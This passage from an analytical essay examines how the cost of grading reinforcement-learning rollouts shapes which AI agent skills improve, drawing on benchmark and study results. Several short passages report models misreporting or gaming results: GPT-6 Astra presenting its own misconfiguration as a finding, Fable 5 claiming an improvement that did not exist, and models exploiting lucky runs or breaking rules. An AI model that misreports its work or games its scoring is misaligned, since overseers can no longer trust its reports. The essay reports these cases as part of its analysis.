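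Some graders are cheap enough to use on every attempt, so there is no need to choose which attempts to grade. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a decision model, which returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Using it to score every action of every rollout cost $22 to $30 per training run. Adding these scores to the usual reward for success raised a small policy's success rate from 72.8% to 82.9% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 71.4% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

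The wording of the question mattered more than the number of grades. The ALFWorld improvement came from asking the decision model whether each action had helped. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether the task would succeed, the policy reached only 69.3%, worse than with no action scores. The model saw the finished rollout, so it gave much the same answer for every action. In both environments a free programmatic check still supplied the final result, so the experiment doesn't show that cheap scores can replace an expensive verdict.

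### Grading while the attempt is still running

SeekJudge runs two parts of its judge during the rollout, which shortens the wait for grades but leaves the number of grades unchanged. One part describes what changed on the screen, and the other identifies the button or field the agent clicked. Both can run early because they need only the steps taken so far, but the final verdict has to wait until the rollout ends.

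Wan and colleagues trained the same policy with and without this overlap. The overlap reduced overhead, which shortened the average round of interaction from 58.5 seconds to 48.8. The saving was largest in Chrome, where overhead fell from 24.1 seconds to 8.1, and smallest on operating-system tasks, where it fell from 10.2 to 6.2.

Grading rollouts before they finish can reduce the savings from skipping grades. Chen, Cheang and Patel discarded 60% of the rollouts they started in one run, and a judge that works alongside the policy would already have processed part of each discarded rollout. Early grading suits developers who have idle processors and little time, but those who pay for each call to a commercial judge might do better to wait until they know which rollouts need grading.

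### Which methods researchers have tested on long tasks

The evidence from training is limited to tasks much shorter than the five hours a banker needs for one of Dücker and colleagues' assignments.

| Method | Used to train a policy? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tournament | Yes | Travel plans and research reports, using search tools |
| Proof check on the majority answer | Yes | Written answers to mathematics problems |
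| Stopping similar groups early | Yes | Household tasks of up to 30 actions |
| Rubric written once per task | No | Software repairs of up to 30 or 50 turns |
| Judges turned into programs | No | Pairs of written answers |
| Inspecting only unresolved conditions | Yes | Desktop tasks |
| Grading during the rollout | Yes | Desktop tasks of up to 15 actions |
| Scoring every action cheaply | Yes | Household tasks and online shopping |

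The research reports in the tournament study come closest to long-horizon work that no program can check. Among attempts that produced a valid report, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate of 64.3% for the policy trained by tournament and 25.2% for the policy trained on individual scores. The tournament policy produced a valid report 99% of the time, compared with 17% for the policy trained on individual scores and 32% for the model before reinforcement learning. The other two failed mostly because they ran out of room in their context. A program can detect a missing report at almost no cost, so part of what the policy learned from the tournament didn't require an expensive judge.

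### What can go wrong in rollouts that nobody grades carefully

Every rule for rationing grades leaves some rollouts without an accurate grade, and it may repeatedly skip the same kind of failure. In Zhai and Wang's preliminary test, the early-stopping rule wrongly ended four groups that contained both successes and failures. All four came from the same type of task and began with the same drawer-by-drawer search. Losing four groups is a small loss, but a rule that removes the same kind of task throughout training gives the policy less practice at it.

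Rules based on doubt or disagreement have a different weakness. If every rollout makes the same mistake, or every program in a committee shares the same bias, there is no disagreement to trigger a closer look. Such a rule may escalate confident false successes last, although developers most need to examine those rollouts.

Grading a random sample of rollouts avoids this bias but may find a rare failure late. Suppose a run has 51,200 rollouts and experts grade 1% of them, or 512. A failure that occurs in one rollout in 1,000 will appear about 51 times in the run, but the experts have a 60% chance of never seeing it. If training makes the failure ten times as common, the chance of missing it falls below 1%. Random audits are therefore better at catching an exploit that has already spread than at stopping it early.

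Finding a failure also isn't the same as training it away. Survey statisticians correct for partial sampling by giving each sampled case extra weight. Applied to grades, where q is the probability of an audit, the reward for an audited rollout would be

cheap grade + (accurate grade − cheap grade) / q

and the reward for any other rollout would be the cheap grade. If the cheap judge gives a false success 1 and q is 5%, an audit changes its reward to 1 − 20 = −19. The average over many audits is zero, as it should be.

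GRPO undoes most of this correction. Suppose a group contains four real successes and four false ones, and the cheap judge passes all eight. If every rollout were graded accurately, the real successes would have advantages of +1 and the false ones −1. With 5% of rollouts audited and the reward corrected, the averages are only about +0.07 and −0.07, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the extra weight. The developer pays for 5% of the accurate grades and gets about 7% of the signal against false successes, which is enough only if the cheap judge is right about nearly everything else.

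The timing of accurate grades also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The early comparisons came from an agent that did not yet play this way, so they did not train the reward predictor to give such play a low reward.

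## Whether skills that are costly to grade lag behind

If developers choose which skills to train based on grading cost, agents should be weakest at valuable work that only an expert can judge. In late 2026 they often are. But they have overtaken experts at persuasion, which people have to grade, and they still trail the best players at games that a program can score for free.

### The order in which developers took up domains

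The current wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1 model, which trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain. Office workflows followed, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. A program can check much of this work, for instance by comparing a pivot table with a reference solution, but it can't easily check some of the other office tasks Barber and Denain list, such as making slides from a brief.

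This order fits the grading-cost view, except that developers had already used reinforcement learning to make models more helpful. No program could check helpfulness, so instead of leaving it until last, they trained it against a proxy, using grades from human preferences or from a model applying written principles.

Coding environments have also moved beyond what tests can check. One founder described a shift from tasks that only require certain tests to pass towards settings with the kind of project tracker and code editor a software engineer uses. A researcher pointed out that grading is harder when many solutions may pass the tests but some make better design trade-offs. Developers are buying these environments anyway, because coding is a huge market.

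Leading laboratories don't publish how they divide training between domains, and even their suppliers often don't know. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to produce examples to imitate. So when a model is weak at some skill, outsiders usually can't tell whether its developer tried to train that skill, or with what grader.

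### Results on cheaply graded work

Some scores on cheaply graded work are close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

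Models can fall short of mastery even when a skill is graded automatically. In the strategy card game *Slay the Spire*, the software reports a win or a loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models also struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced as a benchmark in July.

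A model can also lead in one skill and trail in another when both are cheap to grade. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. Programs can grade both subjects, so the difference probably comes from what each company chose to train or how well it did so.

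### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do and that is costly to grade. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

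*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and produced a report, but only someone who understood the experiment could see that its conclusion was wrong.

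*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

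The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This supports the grading-cost view, because a developer who used such a model as the judge would reward the worse reports. Recognising the better ones might require a human grader.

The price of grading can't by itself explain the gap between the two leaders, since Anthropic and OpenAI face similar prices for expert graders. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart on its office work. One company may have spent more on this kind of work or found a better way to train it.

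### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a closer comparison because maintainers can judge the same changes that tests do. Their review is a more expensive check, but the subject and its commercial value stay the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

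Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code, with correctness as the minimum (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent works alone on one open issue in a code repository. *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI's review of the second version, reports that the grade comes from hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers, which covers regressions, style and the project's conventions. Epoch AI did not have enough information to judge the benchmark's quality.

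Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Coding is the most heavily trained professional skill, but the leading model in that comparison is still well short of the maximum when the standard includes things that tests miss.

Part of that shortfall comes from the scoring. A change that must satisfy both the tests and a rubric can't succeed more often than one that must satisfy only the tests, so adding a requirement lowers the score even if agents are equally good at everything. Most of the cost of grading with a rubric comes from writing it. Once Raghavendra and colleagues had a rubric for a repair, a model applied it for about a third of a cent per patch. If maintainers' rubrics hold up in training at a similar cost, they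 are scarce because they are expensive to write, and the gap should close as developers buy more of them.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that research judgement improved quickly, although it seems like a skill that should lag because the value of a good choice of experiment may take months to become clear. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the tested model proposes another experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100 GPU or 120 hours have passed. Because Opus 4.8 does the programming for every tested model, differences in score should come from how the models choose and interpret experiments.

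Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks in AI research, six times per task, though two models refused one task. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline. The main measure compares how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

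compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing the models used, show no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

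This is weaker evidence against the grading-cost view than it first appears, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, with a script scoring each submission. At $3 per GPU-hour, a full attempt costs $120 in computing before any model fees. Each task also took about 30 hours to design and implement, or $4,500 at $150 an hour, a rate inferred from Mechanize's job advertisement. For a developer training this skill on similar tasks, both expenses would be a much bigger concern than the cost of grading.

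Models did much worse when they had to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new technique for training models. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gains, but this fell to 15% after correcting for slower training and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement, although the model reported one.

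Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The benchmark was scored automatically, but researchers had to read the transcripts to learn that part of the improvement was due to chance. Grading accurately therefore took far more work than computing the score, as the grading-cost view would predict for open-ended research. Each attempt also used about $9,000 of computing at the same assumed rent, so a group of 64 would cost about $576,000 before grading. These models are also older than Opus 5.5, so their results can't safely be compared directly with those from TasteVal.

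### Persuasion

Persuasion is a better counterexample, because grading it requires a person to hear the argument and then report an opinion or give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human experts included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

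DeepSeek used 512 outputs per training step for R1-Zero. At that rate, those 18,978 conversations would supply only about 37 steps, so training persuasion directly against human reactions would be slow, even though each grade would cost less than an hour of a banker's time.

Developers may not have needed to train this skill directly. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to how much information AI could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Any large language model writes quickly and has wide knowledge. The result shows that AI can overtake experts at a skill that is costly to grade, but the explanation may not apply to a merger model, where supplying more information faster doesn't correct a faulty formula.

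### The transfer argument

Training on mathematics, code and office software may also improve skills that nobody graded, if it makes a model better at planning and at checking its own work. Patel and Kourabi hold a similar view, citing o3's ability to work out where photographs were taken, which it was not trained to do. One researcher told Barber and Denain that training tasks should resemble one another and draw on shared skills, which would make such transfer more likely. Karpathy is more doubtful and expects skills that depend on generalisation to lag.

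Transfer doesn't have to be strong to be the better purchase. Let t be the improvement in an expensive skill from one cheaply graded rollout on a different skill, as a share of the improvement from one accurately graded rollout on the expensive skill itself. The cheap training is better value for the expensive skill if

t > cost of a cheap rollout and its grade / cost of an expensive rollout and its grade

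At $1 per rollout and the illustrative grading prices used earlier, a rollout costs $1.01 with a programmatic check and $101 with an expert grade, so the threshold is 1%. A developer whose only alternative is an expert should prefer to train on code even if only 2% of the benefit carries over to writing memos. If a strong model judge can grade the memos at $1 each, the threshold rises to about 50%.

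Memo-writing would still lag behind coding. By this rough estimate, each rollout would improve coding 50 times as much as memo-writing, so the gap would grow even though the developer was spending its money sensibly. Even when transfer is the cheapest way to improve a skill that is expensive to grade, that skill can still lag because of grading cost. The estimate also ignores anything memo-writing requires that a model can't learn from coding.

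Freelance work offers some evidence for transfer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields including architecture, animation and audio, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Laboratories may have trained models on work in some of these fields, and the newer models had better supporting software, so transfer probably explains only part of the rise.

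Expensive grading doesn't explain all the remaining failures on this index either. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 35.7% of earlier failures involved incomplete or malformed files and 45.6% fell below professional standards. A program can detect many missing or broken files cheaply.

Other results suggest that transfer is limited. The founder who said that mathematical skill carries over poorly was describing the domain that is cheapest to grade. In Epoch AI's November test, two models with similar benchmark results scored 17 points apart. If benchmark skills carried over fully, the two would have scored about the same.

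Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) offers some evidence on when training carries over beyond the cases trained on. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The study concerns conduct rather than professional skill, but it suggests that a developer who trains on a close imitation of a test may get less transfer than one who trains on something broader, even though the imitation is easier to score.

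### Rival explanations for a lag

Task length is the most serious alternative to grading cost as an explanation for any lag, since work that takes an expert to judge also tends to take many steps. The following table roughly classifies the skills above by whether accurate grading is expensive and whether the agent has to take many actions.

| Skill | Expensive to grade? | Many actions? | Behind the best people? |
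|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problems | No | No | No |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing experiments in TasteVal | No | Yes | No |
| Code that maintainers accept | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Freelance projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's own work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | No |

Grading cost gives the wrong prediction for *Slay the Spire* and persuasion, while the number of actions gives the wrong prediction only for TasteVal. Measuring length in human hours instead of actions would also give the wrong prediction for mathematics, where one problem can take an expert days. Seven cases chosen for their interest aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but they don't favour grading cost.

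Skills that are costly to grade could also lag because training data for them is scarce. The internet has many solved mathematics problems and finished programs, but few complete records of how someone planned a research project, including the ideas they dropped. The models Epoch AI used also had trouble picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many of the organisation's graphics. A better grader would help only if the model sometimes produced a good chart for it to reward.

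Low commercial value may explain slow progress at board games, which few customers would pay for a model to play. It is a poor explanation for slow progress at writing office reports or code that maintainers accept, because laboratories compete to sell models that do both. The grading-cost view at least gives a reason why a developer might want to train these two skills but hold back.

Skills that are costly to grade are hard to measure, so researchers can easily miss a real lag or see one that doesn't exist. A mathematics benchmark can use hundreds of problems and several attempts at each, whereas each model's October average from Epoch AI is based on 11 attempts. If scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, that average would have a standard error of about six points. Such a test might not show for months whether a skill was improving.

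The standard for success matters as much. Small failure rates compound across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long task, so a model looks much weaker when scored on fully acceptable reports than on individual requirements. Epoch AI's test also drops tasks as models master them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful, but it also means the test will tend to show models falling short.

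Scores on benchmarks that are easy to grade can overstate a model's skill. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, so part of the gap between a 98% mathematics score and an 82% office score may come from inflation in the mathematics score. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the first counts problems solved and the second counts requirements met.

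### An experiment that would isolate price

A direct test would train copies of one model on one skill, with the same tasks and number of rollouts, and change only the grader. Short research reports based on a dataset would suit this test, because a program can check a few of their features while an expert can judge the whole report. With five passes over 200 tasks and 16 rollouts per task in each pass, each copy would produce 16,000 rollouts. The costs below assume $0.60 per rollout, the average on the banking tasks.

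| Grader | One grade | 16,000 grades | Rollouts and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model judge | $0.01 | $160 | $9,760 |
| Strong agentic judge | $2 | $32,000 | $41,600 |
| Expert | $100 | $1,600,000 | $1,609,600 |

Most researchers can't afford the full expert run. They could stop it after 1,000 rollouts, when grading would have cost $100,000, and compare all the policies at that point. They should also train another copy of the model using a program that checks only format, to show how much of any improvement can be achieved without judgement.

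Experts who had no part in the rubric or the grading would then compare reports on new tasks, without knowing which policy wrote each one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a policy that wins 60% of comparisons, the researchers would need about 194 comparisons, or $19,400 at $100 each. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780. They should also repeat each training run several times, because results vary between runs, and split the comparisons among the runs.

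Comparing the judges over equal numbers of rollouts would show whether an agent learns more from expensive grades, but a developer cares about which judge gives better results for the same money. A rollout and a grade from the small judge cost $0.61 together, so the $41,600 for the strong judge's run would buy about 68,000 rollouts with the small judge, or 4.3 times as many. A second run with the small judge at that size would show whether more practice makes up for worse grades.

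Another run could use the strong judge's verdicts with enough random errors added to match the small judge's error rate. If the resulting policy did better than the one trained with the small judge, the small judge's systematic errors would probably explain the gap, and more rollouts would not reliably close it.

Researchers could also study the effect of price alone, at much lower cost, by taking a coding skill with reliable tests, pretending that each test run costs $100, and giving the policy only as many grades as a fixed budget would buy. The skill, data, task length and accuracy of the tests would all stay the same. This would measure the damage from having fewer grades, but not the damage from replacing them with a proxy.

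If the policy trained with the strong judge did better with equal rollouts but worse with equal spending, accurate grades would be useful but not worth their price. If it did better in both comparisons, a developer who trained on cheap grades to save money would get a worse agent for the same budget. If the experts saw little difference between any of the trained policies and the original model, the lag would probably have another cause, such as missing data or a model too weak to produce a good report for any grader to reward.
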